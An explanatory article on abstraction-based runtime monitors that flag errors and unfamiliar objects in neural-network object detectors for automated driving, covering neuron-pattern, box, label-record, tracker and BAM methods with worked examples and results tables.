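# Chih-Hong Cheng's abstraction-based monitors for object detectors

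## What is an abstraction-based monitor, and why would an object detector need one?

An object detector is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a camera image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each item, called a detection, consists of a box marking where the object is, a class label such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Self-driving cars use detectors to find other road users. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four ways the output can be wrong. The detector can miss an object, report one that does not exist, give an object the wrong class, or draw its box too big or too small.

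These errors are easy to count in the laboratory, where people have labelled the test images by hand, but a car on the road has no such labels. A conventional safety check can compare a measured speed or pressure with a limit. Nothing on board contains the true list of pedestrians ahead, so every check on a detector in use has to be indirect. It also has to be fast, because at ten images a second, the car travels for another tenth of a second before braking for each image in which an error goes unnoticed.

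A runtime monitor is a separate check that runs alongside a system in use and raises an alarm when an output looks wrong. The computer scientist Chih-Hong Cheng has worked with several teams on abstraction-based monitors, which compare what a network does in operation with a compact summary, or abstraction, of its training data. After a doctorate at the Technical University of Munich, he worked mainly at ABB, DENSO and the research institutes fortiss and Fraunhofer IKS, according to the University of Oldenburg's *Chih-Hong Cheng* page. He moved to Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg in 2024 and has since become a professor at Oldenburg, according to that university's appointment notice.

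Cheng developed his monitors for object detectors with two groups. With Yuhang Chen, Jun Yan and Rongjie Yan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, he built monitors from training labels and a relaxed object tracker. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (2021) introduced these monitors, and Yan, Li and colleagues later extended them in *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions*. With Changshun Wu, Weicheng He and Saddek Bensalem in Grenoble and Xiaowei Huang in Liverpool, he built BAM (Box Abstraction-based Monitor), which draws boxes around a detector's internal features and is described in *BAM* (2024).

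### The usual checks

A detector can output only the classes in its training data. In this work, an object is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of those classes and out-of-distribution (OoD) if it does not. If a detector trained only on cars, trucks and pedestrians labels a camel, the label will be wrong. Other researchers use OoD more broadly, to include fog or pedestrians in unfamiliar clothes. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues warn against equating OoD with danger, because some OoD inputs are harmless and networks also fail on ID inputs.

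One established check compares the boxes from the cameras with boxes from a second sensor, such as lidar (which measures distance with laser light) or radar, and raises an alarm where they disagree. Ferreira and colleagues rate such comparisons as very powerful for tasks that involve geometry, such as detection. Chen and colleagues object that additional sensors have faults of their own, and *TRIM* (2026) adds that extra hardware bought only for monitoring is not always economical in production vehicles. A second sensor is still worth using where a car already has one, and Chen and colleagues themselves present their method partly as a way to have monitors of more than one design.

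Using the detector's own confidence score takes less work, since every detection already comes with one and a monitor need only reject detections with low scores. In a classifier, a network that assigns one label to a whole image, the score usually comes from softmax, a formula that turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers look like probabilities, but a high score does not always mean the label is likely to be right. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified around 4,000 of them as digits with a score between 0.95 and 1.

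Calibration is meant to fix this by adjusting the scores so that detections with a score of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten. A simple method is to divide the raw outputs by a constant before applying softmax. With a constant of 3 and a cut-off of 0.6, the tutorial's digit classifier rejected a large part of the clothing and still performed well on digits. But engineers have to calibrate on a dataset, and Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows the distribution of real-world driving, which may also differ considerably between drivers.

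Dropout is another way to estimate uncertainty. The monitor runs the image through the network several times, switching off a random selection of neurons each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. Ferreira and colleagues find that the available approximations of this sort are either too slow for real-time use or too unreliable for safety-critical systems, though they expect that to change.

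### An interval as a monitor

An abstraction-based monitor checks a new value against a summary of the values seen in training, without using the network's confidence. Suppose the training data contain two cars, of sizes 2 and 5 in some unit. The simplest abstraction of those two numbers is the interval [2, 5]. In operation, the monitor accepts a car of size 3.5, although no such car occurred in training, and raises an alarm for a car of size 6. Even with a million training cars, the monitor would store only two numbers and make two comparisons per check.

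The idea comes from program analysis, where engineers replace the exact set of values a program can produce with a simpler set. The simpler set is "sound" if it contains every value in the exact one. These monitors are sound if they accept every value recorded in training. A proposition in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) states that the paper's monitor never rejects an input used to build it.

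This guarantee covers only the recorded data, so the monitor can still raise false alarms and miss errors. A real car close to the camera may measure 6, which would trigger an alarm on a correct detection. If the detector mistakes a garden shed for a car, the shed may measure 3.5 and raise no alarm. Soundness is also easy to achieve. The interval [0, 1000] is as sound as [2, 5] but would catch almost nothing, so a monitor's usefulness depends on how tightly the abstraction fits, which only experiments can show.

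Henzinger and colleagues prove a stronger result for abstractions that have converged, meaning that no new example of a known class would enlarge them. A converged monitor accepts every correct prediction, so a rejection means that the input does not belong to the predicted class. Convergence is nearly impossible to check for a real road, because it covers every car the vehicle might ever meet. False alarms occur because the record is still incomplete. Even a converged monitor can accept a wrong prediction, because an object of any class may produce a value inside the interval.

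Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) argue in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* that soundness is useful for certification. When their monitor reports an unseen pattern, that pattern is guaranteed to be absent from the record. They expect safety assessors to accept this more easily than a statistical claim, which holds only as long as conditions on the road resemble those in the test set.

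### From neuron patterns to boxes

That paper, published at the DATE conference in 2019, began this line of work. Its monitor checks a layer near the end of an image classifier, where neurons tend to respond to high-level features. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so each neuron in the layer is either on or off for a given image. After training, the engineers run the training images through the network again and store, for each class, the on/off patterns of the images it classified correctly. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if a new image's pattern is not among those stored for the predicted class.

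Exact matching proved too strict, so the monitor can also accept any pattern that differs from a stored one in at most a chosen number of neurons. On handwritten digits, the classifier got 1.19% of the validation images wrong, or 119 in 10,000. The published rates imply that exact matching would raise 766 alarms per 10,000 images, 82 of them on misclassified ones. Allowing a difference of up to two neurons cuts the alarms to 60, of which 19 fall on misclassified images. This about triples the share of alarms that mark real errors, but the monitor then misses 100 of the 119 errors. In a second experiment, on German stop signs with up to three neurons allowed to differ, 54.54% of alarms marked a real misclassification, the highest share in the paper.

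The patterns were also hard to store. Cheng and colleagues kept them in binary decision diagrams, a compressed form of yes/no table, and put the practical limit at around 200 neurons. For the stop signs, they monitored only a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons, the ones with the most influence on the result. Henzinger and colleagues could build the same kind of monitor for a whole layer of 40 neurons, but ran out of memory (8 GB) with a layer of 84.

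Their replacement was a box, which stores the lowest and highest value each neuron took in training. This is the interval from the car example, repeated for each neuron. A layer of 84 neurons therefore needs 168 numbers per box, however many images were used to build it. On the digits, building boxes for four layers took about 8 seconds, while building on/off patterns for a single layer took 48. Checking 10,000 images took 2 seconds with boxes and 17 with patterns. The 8 seconds exclude a preparatory step that took another 159 seconds on average.

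The main weakness of boxes is that they can include values unlike any in the training data. Suppose two neurons take the values (1, 9) for one training image and (9, 1) for another. The smallest box around both points also contains (9, 9), which resembles neither. Henzinger and colleagues therefore sort the training vectors of each class into clusters and draw one box per cluster, which leaves out the gaps between clusters. They also tried a tighter shape, the octagon, which adds a limit on every pair of neurons. Octagons on one layer took 121 seconds, while boxes on four layers took 2 seconds and found more unfamiliar images with fewer false warnings.

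To test this, they trained classifiers on some of the classes in a dataset and used the remaining classes as unfamiliar inputs. Adding the known classes' test images to the record removed the false alarms and hardly reduced the number of unfamiliar images caught, which fits their explanation that gaps in the record cause false alarms. For traffic signs, the record was too sparse because there were fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so they had to use coarser clusters and enlarge the boxes by 10%.

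Boxes also originated separately in Cheng's own work. Seven months earlier, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) had recorded minimum and maximum neuron values in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, for a network from Audi that computes where a car should steer next. They wanted a mathematical proof about the network's output. The proof relied on neuron values staying within the range seen in training, so a monitor had to check this on the road. Cheng and colleagues already noted that plain boxes can be far too loose, and in some cases they also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons. The 2023 tutorial describes the two discoveries as independent.

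The tutorial reports that a later team still used on/off patterns, storing them as plain arrays on graphics processors, and got state-of-the-art results. The memory limit therefore came from the decision diagrams, not the patterns. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) develops the box approach by replacing its yes/no test with a distance.

### Many detections in one image

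The pattern monitor and Henzinger's box monitor were built for classifiers, which give one answer per image, so the monitor checks one vector of neuron values and returns one verdict. A detector returns a set of bounding boxes, and a single street scene may contain three cars and a camel. Each detection needs its own verdict. If the monitor works on neuron values, it also needs a feature vector (the list of values the network computed for that object at the chosen layer) for each detection. A detector can also get an object's position or size wrong, so a monitor can check those too.

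Missed objects are harder to catch. As *TRIM* points out, a missed object may leave no candidate detection, so a monitor that only checks detections one at a time can't flag it. Catching such errors takes information from outside the current list of detections, such as the previous image.

### Measuring a monitor

Precision is the share of a monitor's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of the detector's errors that set off an alarm. If a detector makes 80 errors and its monitor raises 50 alarms, 40 of them on real errors, precision is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and recall is 40 out of 80, or 50%. For the detector itself, precision is the share of its boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives the usual rule for a match, which is that the area shared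 by the detector's box and the object's true box must be at least half of the area they cover together.

Papers on OoD objects more often report FPR95. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) describe the filter as scoring each detection and changing its label to "OoD" if the score reaches a threshold. The experimenters first set the threshold so that the filter keeps 95% of ID detections, say 950 out of 1,000. FPR95 is the percentage of detections on OoD objects that still get through, so lower is better. If 60 out of 200 get through, FPR95 is 30%.

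FPR95 does not depend on how common OoD objects are, so it is convenient for comparing filters but a poor guide to how often a filter's alarms will be right in use. In this example, the filter rejects 50 ID detections and 140 OoD ones, so about 74% of its alarms are right. On a road with only 20 OoD detections for every 1,000 ID ones, the same filter would reject 50 ID detections and 14 OoD ones, and only about 22% of its alarms would be right.

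The two groups of papers use "positive" in opposite senses. For Chen and colleagues, a positive is an alarm, so a false positive is an alarm raised when there was no error. For Wu and colleagues, a positive is a detection that the filter accepts as ID, so a false positive is an OoD object that the filter accepts.

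## How can training labels and object tracking expose a wrong detection?

The two monitors that Chen and colleagues published in 2021 check only a detector's output, not its neurons, so engineers can attach them to detectors of any design. Data-label abstraction compares each detection with the places and sizes at which objects of that class appeared in the training labels. Post-algorithm abstraction tracks an object from one image to the next and checks that its class stays the same. The paper opens with an example of an error for each monitor. In the first, a pedestrian is detected in a part of the image where no training pedestrian appeared, and in the second, an object's detected class changes to motorcycle between two images.

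### A record of where objects appear

Road users appear in fairly predictable places in images from a camera fixed to a car. In one test image, the detector labelled a traffic light "van". The monitor raised an alarm because no van in the training labels was that small in that part of the image.

To build the record, engineers divide the image into regions and assign each labelled object to the region that contains the centre of its box. They follow the object through a fixed number λ of consecutive images and note its region and size in each one. This sequence is the object's trace. The symbol ⊥ means "not in the image", so a trace can also show an object arriving or leaving.

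The monitor keeps a dictionary of traces for each class and stores each size in a trace as a range. If a new training trace passes through the same regions as a stored one, the monitor widens the stored ranges to include it. Otherwise, it adds the new trace as a separate entry.

The paper works through an example with six regions, r1 to r6, and λ = 2. A big car enters the image in r3 with size 2.8 and then moves to r6, where its size is 2.9. These two steps become the first two entries. A hatchback also moves from r3 to r6, with sizes 2.7 and 3, so the monitor widens the second entry to [2.7, 2.8] in r3 and [2.9, 3] in r6. The hatchback then stays in r6 while its size changes to 2.8, which needs a new entry. Finally, a small car enters in r2 with size 2 and moves to r5 with size 3, adding two more. The finished dictionary for cars has five entries:

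| Movement | Size in the earlier image | Size in the later image |
|---|---|---|
| ⊥ to r3 | none | 2.8 |
| r3 to r6 | 2.7 to 2.8 | 2.9 to 3 |
| r6 to r6 | 3 | 2.8 |
| ⊥ to r2 | none | 2 |
| r2 to r5 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the detector reports a car in r3 with size 2.8 and then in r6 with size 3.2. The dictionary contains this movement, but 3.2 exceeds the upper limit of 3, so the monitor reports an abnormal size. A car with sizes 2.7 and 2.9 would pass, although no training car had that combination.

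Trucks have their own dictionary. The only truck in the example moved from r2 to r5 and then left the image. If the detector reports a truck moving from r2 to r4, the monitor finds no entry with those regions and reports an abnormal location, whatever the truck's size.

The same lookup can reveal that the detector has lost an object. The monitor allows a truck to disappear from r5, because the training truck did, but raises an alarm for abnormal object loss if a truck disappears from r2. The check works only for objects the detector has already found once, since an object it never finds has no trace. Catching those as well is much harder. *TRIM* uses a detector's internal activity to predict whether it has missed anything in a lidar scan. When set to catch 95% of the scans with a missed object, it also raises an alarm on 75.9% of the scans without one.

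When a box near a region border moves by a few pixels, its object can end up in a different region. Chen and colleagues suggest shifting the centre of each training object by up to a small distance δ and adding the resulting traces to the record. In their example, a car near a corner of r3 adds three traces, which start in r2, r5 and r6. The extra traces prevent some false alarms but also make the record less strict.

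The record also depends on the camera's position and angle, because its regions are parts of the image. If engineers mounted the camera higher or tilted it, the same truck would fall in a different region. They would then need a new record, or a version of the method that uses positions on the road. Chen and colleagues say the method extends easily to three dimensions, but they tested it only on flat images.

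### Tracking an object with its class hidden

A changing class label can be dangerous even when the detector finds the object every time. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the 2018 Uber accident in Tempe, Arizona. Different sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the system did not settle on one class for her, so it could not predict her path.

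In a self-driving car, the detector passes its output to an object tracker, a program that links each object to the same object in the next image. Standard trackers treat the detector's classes as correct and link only objects of the same class. If the detector labels a car as a car in one image and as a van in the next, such a tracker records that a car has disappeared and a van has arrived.

Post-algorithm abstraction relaxes the tracker so that this error becomes visible. For each object in the earlier image, the monitor:

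1. hides the object's class;
2. runs the tracker to estimate where the object is in the new image;
3. collects every new detection whose centre lies within a distance δ of that estimate;
4. restores the classes of these candidates and raises an alarm if the object's old class is not among them.

The paper uses the letter δ both for this search radius and for the shift at region borders, but they are separate settings.

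The monitor collects several candidates because a tracker that ignores class can confuse neighbouring objects. Suppose a car and a truck drive side by side, and the detector relabels the car "van". The tracker might link the old truck to this van. If the monitor considered only that candidate, it would raise a false alarm about the truck. A wide enough radius makes both the van and the truck candidates for each old object. The monitor then raises no alarm about the old truck, because one of the candidates is a truck, but it reports a class flip for the old car, because neither candidate is a car.

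An alarm about a changed label shows that one of the two labels is wrong, but not which one. In one test sequence, the detector labelled a bus "truck" and then, in a later image, "tram". "Truck" was correct because buses and trucks share a class in that dataset. The monitor would raise the same alarm if the detector had started with "tram" and corrected itself. If the detector had called the bus a tram in every image, the monitor would have had no label change to report.

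### What a bound on tracking error guarantees

Chen and colleagues claim that the monitor is guaranteed to detect class flips if the tracker's estimate is always within δ of the object's real position, but this guarantee does not follow from their definitions.

If the tracking error stays within δ and the detector still finds the real object, that object is always among the candidates. If its class has not changed, the monitor will therefore find the old class and raise no false alarm. The monitor can still miss a class flip, because a different object nearby can have the old class.

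A counterexample, which is not in the paper, needs only two cars. Suppose δ is 20 pixels and the tracker estimates that car A is now at pixel 100 along a horizontal line. The detector finds car A at pixel 105, a tracking error of 5 pixels and well within the bound, but labels it "van". It also finds a second car, B, at pixel 112 and labels it correctly. Both detections lie within 20 pixels of the estimate, so the candidates' classes are "van" and "car". The monitor raises no alarm because car A's old class, "car", is among them. This problem does not arise in the paper's own illustration because the relabelled car's neighbour is a truck.

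Guaranteeing that the monitor catches a flip requires a different condition, that no other detection of the old class lies within δ of the estimate. When this holds, the monitor raises an alarm however large the tracking error is. But the condition often fails in traffic, where cars queue behind one another and pedestrians walk in groups. Engineers therefore have to balance false alarms against missed flips when they choose δ. A larger δ tolerates more tracking error and so causes fewer false alarms, but it also makes it more likely that a nearby object of the old class will cause the monitor to miss a flip.

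### Tests on recorded driving

Chen and colleagues tested both monitors on KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues recorded it from a station wagon in and around Karlsruhe, in daylight, on five days in autumn 2011, as they describe in *Vision meets Robotics*. The labels distinguish eight classes, with separate classes for cars and vans.

The team built the label record from eleven KITTI scenarios and tested on others. They divided each 1242-by-375-pixel image into a 9-by-6 grid of 54 regions. For location and size, they set λ to 1, so the monitor checked each image separately and ignored movement. For object loss, they set λ to 2 and treated disappearances at two sides of the image as normal. They set the tracking radius δ to 0, which left the tracker's own choice as the only candidate.

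In one experiment, they randomly changed some of the correct labels and boxes and counted how many of these errors the monitors caught. In another, they ran the monitors on the output of a real detector, Faster R-CNN, in five scenarios and judged each alarm by hand. The last two columns of the table are totals for the five scenarios.

| Error | Injected errors caught | False alarms | Correct alarms on detector output | False alarms on detector output |
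|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal location | 27 of 34 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Abnormal size | 47 of 50 | 6 | 42 | 8 |
| Object loss | 109 of 112 | 10 | 486 | 79 |
| Class flip | 180 of 180 | 2 | 153 | 14 |

The perfect score on injected class flips is weak evidence for the claimed guarantee. With δ at 0, a correctly labelled neighbour can mask a flip only if the tracker jumps to that neighbour. No real tracker could meet an error bound of zero, so the protection against false alarms did not apply either. Chen and colleagues attribute both false alarms to a radius too small to include nearby objects.

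The location check did worst. Chen and colleagues attribute its false alarms to the lack of variety in the eleven scenarios and expect more training data to help. More data should reduce false alarms, but it cannot help the monitor catch the seven injected errors it missed, because each new scenario can only add to the places the monitor accepts.

On real detector output, 685 of the 786 alarms were correct, or 87%. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of 84% but doesn't explain the calculation. Both figures mainly reflect object loss, which accounts for 486 of the correct alarms. The location check raised only four alarms in total across the five scenarios. Of the 153 correct class-flip alarms, 78 came from a single scenario.

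These results measure only precision. The team checked the alarms but did not search the recordings for errors that raised no alarm, so nobody knows what share of Faster R-CNN's real mistakes the monitors caught. Recall on injected errors is a poor substitute because a detector's mistakes are not random. A detector is more likely to confuse a van with a car of similar size in a plausible place than to put a pedestrian in the sky. The paper also does not give the number of images in the five scenarios, so readers cannot convert the 101 false alarms into a rate per minute of driving.

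Chen and colleagues set 20 images a second as their minimum speed, which allows 0.05 seconds per image. The average checking time ranged from 0.039 to 0.072 seconds, and only two of the five scenarios met the target. KITTI's cameras take ten images a second, which allows 0.1 seconds per image. All five averages were within that limit, but the slowest check exceeded it in four scenarios. The relaxed tracker took up most of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest using a simpler tracker, or stopping a check when its time runs out, which would leave some images only partly checked.

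### The 2026 extension

Rongjie Yan and Cheng, who both worked on the 2021 paper, extended the work with Chengye Li and Rui Zheng in the journal *Software: Practice and Experience* in 2026. They call the two parts spatial abstraction, which still summarises the training labels region by region, and temporal abstraction, which still relaxes a tracker and compares the original classes afterwards.

The abstract describes tests on public datasets with open-source object detectors, whereas the 2021 experiments used one dataset and one detector. It reports that the monitors identified "most" abnormalities, both in single images and across consecutive ones, but gives no percentages or false-alarm counts. It does not mention a guarantee that the monitor detects class flips.

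### Rules that engineers write themselves

Engineers can also write their own rules for consistent output instead of deriving them from training labels. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that checks such rules as each new image arrives. Engineers state the rules in a formal logic that can refer to objects, their bounding boxes and the order of images.

One of the paper's rules applies to objects that are detected with a confidence above 0.8 and are not near the edge of the image. It requires each one to have been detected in the previous image with a confidence above 0.7. The rule is meant to expose detectors that lose objects from one image to the next, which Balakrishnan and colleagues describe as a frequent fault. If a cyclist disappears for one image, however, the rule is broken only when the cyclist comes back, while the object-loss check of Chen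 and colleagues can raise an alarm when the cyclist disappears. Another rule requires an object's box to overlap its previous box by at least 30%.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran these rules in a driving simulator, in scenes such as a cyclist crossing a badly lit road after sunset. They measured only how long the checks took, not how many errors they caught. A check took about 7 microseconds with two objects in view and around 80 times as long with ten, but still less than a millisecond. These times exclude the separate tracker that PerceMon, their tool, relies on, so they are not comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, whose tracker was the slow part. Cheng and colleagues note in their tutorial that PerceMon slows rapidly as the number of objects grows.

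A hand-written rule can also catch changes in an object's class. Hekmatnejad and colleagues developed a more expressive logic for checking recordings afterwards. One of their rules requires a new object to receive a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. In a KITTI sequence, a detector broke this rule by relabelling a cyclist as a pedestrian in the third image. If the rule proves too strict, engineers can require the right class in four images out of five. The monitor of Chen and colleagues compares only two images at a time and has no such allowance.

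Engineers can read and dispute hand-written rules, which need no training data. But someone has to think of each rule and choose values such as 0.8 and 30%. An engineer is unlikely to write down the smallest plausible size of a van in each of 54 regions, but data-label abstraction computes these sizes automatically from the labels. It therefore depends on the labels being correct, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues used their logic to find inconsistent labels in public driving datasets. A single wrong label can widen a size range or add a location, and the monitor will then accept similar mistakes from the detector. Post-algorithm abstraction is closer to PerceMon because its one rule, that an object keeps its class, also comes from engineers rather than data.

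Researchers have more recently tried to state rules by example. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe writing formal rules for systems that work on learned representations of their sensor data as an open challenge. In their method, an engineer supplies reference images of a situation, such as a robot gripper holding an object. A pretrained network turns these and the current camera image into lists of numbers, and the monitor treats the situation as present if the lists are close enough. Engineers can then combine such tests into rules about what must happen over time. They no longer need a separate detector for each concept in a rule, but they still have to choose the reference images and calibrate the threshold for a match.

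## How do boxes around a detector's internal features flag unfamiliar objects?

Suppose a detector calls a camel a car in every image of a recording. If the camel is about as big as a car and stands where cars usually appear, neither the label record nor the relaxed tracker will raise an alarm. BAM, which Wu and colleagues presented in 2024, instead compares the internal features the detector computed for the camel with those it computed for cars in training.

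Engineers can add BAM to a trained detector without changing it, which matters because, as Wu and colleagues point out, engineers may not be permitted to alter a pretrained model. Rejecting detections with low softmax scores also leaves the detector unchanged, but it works badly. In *VOS*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured an FPR95 of about 81% for this check on a detector trained on driving scenes, so the check accepted about four in five detections on OoD objects.

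### From an image to a feature vector

Wu and colleagues built BAM for Faster R-CNN, the same type of detector that Chen and colleagues had tested. The detector's backbone first turns the image into a grid of features. A second network uses this grid to propose 1,000 regions that might contain an object. A classifier head computes a class and a final bounding box for each region.

The head contains two layers, FC1 and FC2, which each produce 1,024 values per region. BAM uses the output of one of these layers as the feature vector. Because the head processes every region separately, each detection has its own vector, and the monitor can reject a camel while accepting the three cars beside it.

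### Building the boxes

The construction has four steps:

1. Run the detector on the training images and collect the feature vector of each detection, sorted by predicted class.
2. Divide the m vectors of each class into ⌊m/ρ⌋ clusters, which means m/ρ rounded down. The engineers choose ρ, which is roughly the average number of vectors per cluster. The clustering algorithm, k-means, assigns each vector to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats.
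3. For each cluster, record the lowest and highest value in each of the 1,024 dimensions. These bounds form a box.
4. Enlarge the boxes until the monitor accepts 95% of ID detections.

The first step leaves out detections with low confidence, but it does not check whether the predicted class is right. If the detector confidently mistakes a garden shed for a car in a training image, the car boxes are built partly from the shed's features. Cheng's earlier pattern monitor stored only images that the network had classified correctly.

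The last step is necessary because, with 1,024 dimensions, a new car often has a few values slightly outside the recorded range.

In operation, BAM measures how far a detection's feature vector x lies from each box of the predicted class. If box B has the bounds aᵢ and bᵢ in dimension i, the distance is

d(x, B) = Σᵢ max(aᵢ − xᵢ, 0, xᵢ − bᵢ)

A feature dimension adds nothing to a detection's distance from a box if its value lies within the box's bounds. Otherwise, it adds the gap between the value and the nearer bound. BAM accepts the detection if its distance to at least one box is zero, and otherwise marks it as out-of-distribution (OoD).

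A small example with two dimensions shows how this works. Suppose training produced five vectors for cars: (1, 4), (2, 6), (1.5, 5), (7, 1) and (8, 2). With ρ = 2, the number of clusters is 5/2 rounded down, which is 2. The first three vectors form one cluster and the last two form the other, so the boxes are:

- [1, 2] × [4, 6]
- [7, 8] × [1, 2]

A new detection labelled "car" has the features (5, 4). Its first feature is 3 above the first box's upper bound of 2 and its second is within bounds, so its distance from that box is 3. It misses the second box by 2 in each dimension, a distance of 4. BAM therefore rejects it. A single box around all five vectors, [1, 8] × [1, 6], would accept it.

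Enlarging the boxes can reverse this verdict. If the engineers moved every bound outwards by 2, the second box would become [5, 10] × [−1, 4], with (5, 4) on its corner, and BAM would accept the detection. Therefore, the more the boxes have to grow to admit new cars and meet the 95% target, the more OoD objects they also admit.

BAM relies on an experimental observation by Wu and colleagues that out-of-distribution objects are more likely to produce features outside the boxes.

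### Empty corners

Giving each cluster its own box excludes the gaps between clusters, but a box can still have corners with no training vectors nearby. In the first cluster of the example, the second value rises with the first, from (1, 4) through (1.5, 5) to (2, 6). The box still accepts (1, 6), although no training vector lies near that corner.

The number of corners doubles with each dimension, so a box with 1,024 dimensions has 2¹⁰²⁴ corners, more than 10³⁰⁸. Training data can reach only a tiny fraction of them. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to find the empty corners farthest from the data. The work dealt with image classifiers and came two years before BAM.

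Their method turns each training vector into a string of bits. With two bits per dimension, a value near the lower bound becomes 00, a value near the upper bound becomes 11, and anything in between becomes 01. The three vectors in the example become 0000, 0101 and 1111. The box's four corners are 0000, 0011, 1100 and 1111. Removing the two that contain a training vector leaves 0011, at (1, 6), and 1100, at (2, 4).

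The method then counts how many bits separate each empty corner from the nearest training string, and keeps only corners whose count is above a chosen threshold. Here, both empty corners differ from the nearest string by two bits. Binary decision diagrams, the compressed tables that Cheng had used for on/off patterns, let the program do this filtering without listing the corners one by one. If the monitor has several boxes, the program also discards any corner that lies well inside another box.

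On handwritten digits, Cheng and colleagues drew ten sample vectors from each of 1,000 empty corners and passed them through the rest of the network, which classified many of them with high confidence. They then retrained the network to give all ten digits an equal score of 0.1 for these samples, changing only the layers after the monitored one so that the boxes remained valid. Afterwards, every sample scored about 0.1 for each digit, and accuracy on the test images barely changed, from 98.8% to 98.84%.

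Even after the network is retrained, the monitor still accepts features in the corners, so a second check has to detect the network's low confidence there. It is also unclear how often real images produce such features. Cheng and colleagues altered the pixels of existing images to create some whose features landed in a chosen corner, including a "1" that the network then classified as a "4". Finding such images became difficult when they made the corner regions small, but they could not rule out that such images exist.

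This technique would be hard to apply to BAM directly because BAM's vectors have 1,024 values and would need strings of at least 2,048 bits. The 2022 experiments monitored only 40 neurons for digits and 84 for traffic signs. Cheng and colleagues also suggested using more boxes to cut away the empty corners, which is closer to what BAM does. Small clusters leave less empty space in each box, although step 4 adds some back. With ρ = 1 in the example, each of the five vectors would get its own box. This would leave no empty corners, but before enlargement BAM would accept only exact copies of the training vectors.

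### VOS and the shape of a class

Wu and colleagues compared BAM with Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), which they considered the state of the art. VOS retrains the detector to recognise unfamiliar features. It makes artificial OoD objects because no real ones are available in training.

During training, VOS fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the feature vectors of each class. Each class has its own mean, but all classes share one covariance matrix, which describes how the dimensions vary together. VOS then draws 10,000 random vectors per class and uses the least likely one as a synthetic outlier. Generating feature vectors is easier than generating whole images.

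The detector learns to separate these outliers from real objects by their energy, a single number computed from its raw outputs f₁ to f_K for the K known classes:

E = −log Σₖ wₖ exp(fₖ)

The weights wₖ are also learned. Training pushes the energy below zero for real objects and above zero for synthetic outliers. In operation, a small additional network converts the energy into a score, and VOS marks a detection as OoD if the score is too low.

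Wu and colleagues argue that a single Gaussian describes many classes poorly. Pedestrians, for example, may form several separate clusters, and even one cluster may have an irregular shape. The five training vectors in the example form two clusters, and their mean, (3.9, 3.6), lies in the gap between them. A Gaussian fitted to all five vectors would give (5, 4) a higher probability density than four of them, but (5, 4) lies outside both boxes.

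Gaussians have an advantage over boxes because their covariance matrix captures relationships between dimensions. A Gaussian fitted only to the first cluster would assign (1, 6) a very low likelihood.

VOS uses its Gaussians only to generate outliers for training, and in operation it classifies objects by their energy. Wu and colleagues' argument that VOS encloses the ID data in a convex shape, meaning one without gaps or dents, therefore applies more directly to its training than to its decisions. Energy has no built-in upper limit on each feature, so a vector far beyond all training cars can still be classified as familiar if it produces a large enough output for "car", whereas a box would exclude it. The shape of the Gaussians may still affect the results, since poor Gaussians produce poor outliers, but the experiments did not isolate this effect.

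### Results against VOS

Wu and colleagues tested detectors trained on two driving datasets, KITTI and the larger BDD100K, with three backbones. They took OoD objects from COCO, OpenImages and PASCAL VOC, which are collections of everyday photographs. The table lists FPR95 in percent, with BAM first and VOS second. The results are from 2024, and BAM's developers later found faults in the test sets.

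| Training data | Backbone | COCO | OpenImages | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | ResNet-50 | 37.77 / 48.93 | 31.25 / 41.85 | 47.58 / 53.56 |
| BDD100K | ResNet-101 | 23.41 / 37.27 | 8.52 / 21.26 | 32.47 / 45.70 |
| BDD100K | RegNetX-4.0 | 38.87 / 42.91 | 26.74 / 34.16 | 47.7 / 46.77 |
| KITTI | ResNet-50 | 3.69 / 15.97 | 1.63 / 7.51 | 5.24 / 19.03 |
| KITTI | ResNet-101 | 4.24 / 6.09 | 2.54 / 2.37 | 8.98 / 14.52 |
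| KITTI | RegNetX-4.0 | 7.48 / 12.52 | 5.07 / 5.46 | 9.88 / 14.87 |

BAM had the lower FPR95 in 16 of the 18 cases, and VOS was slightly better in the other two. The paper highlights the 14 cases where BAM improved FPR95 by at least 10%, but this percentage is relative. A fall from 6.09% to 4.24%, for example, is a 30% improvement but means fewer than two extra rejections per 100 OoD detections. Only seven improvements exceed ten percentage points.

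The backbone also made a large difference. On BDD100K with COCO, VOS with ResNet-101 let through 37.27% of the OoD detections, slightly less than BAM with ResNet-50 (37.77%). Even in its best result on these datasets, BAM let through 23.41%.

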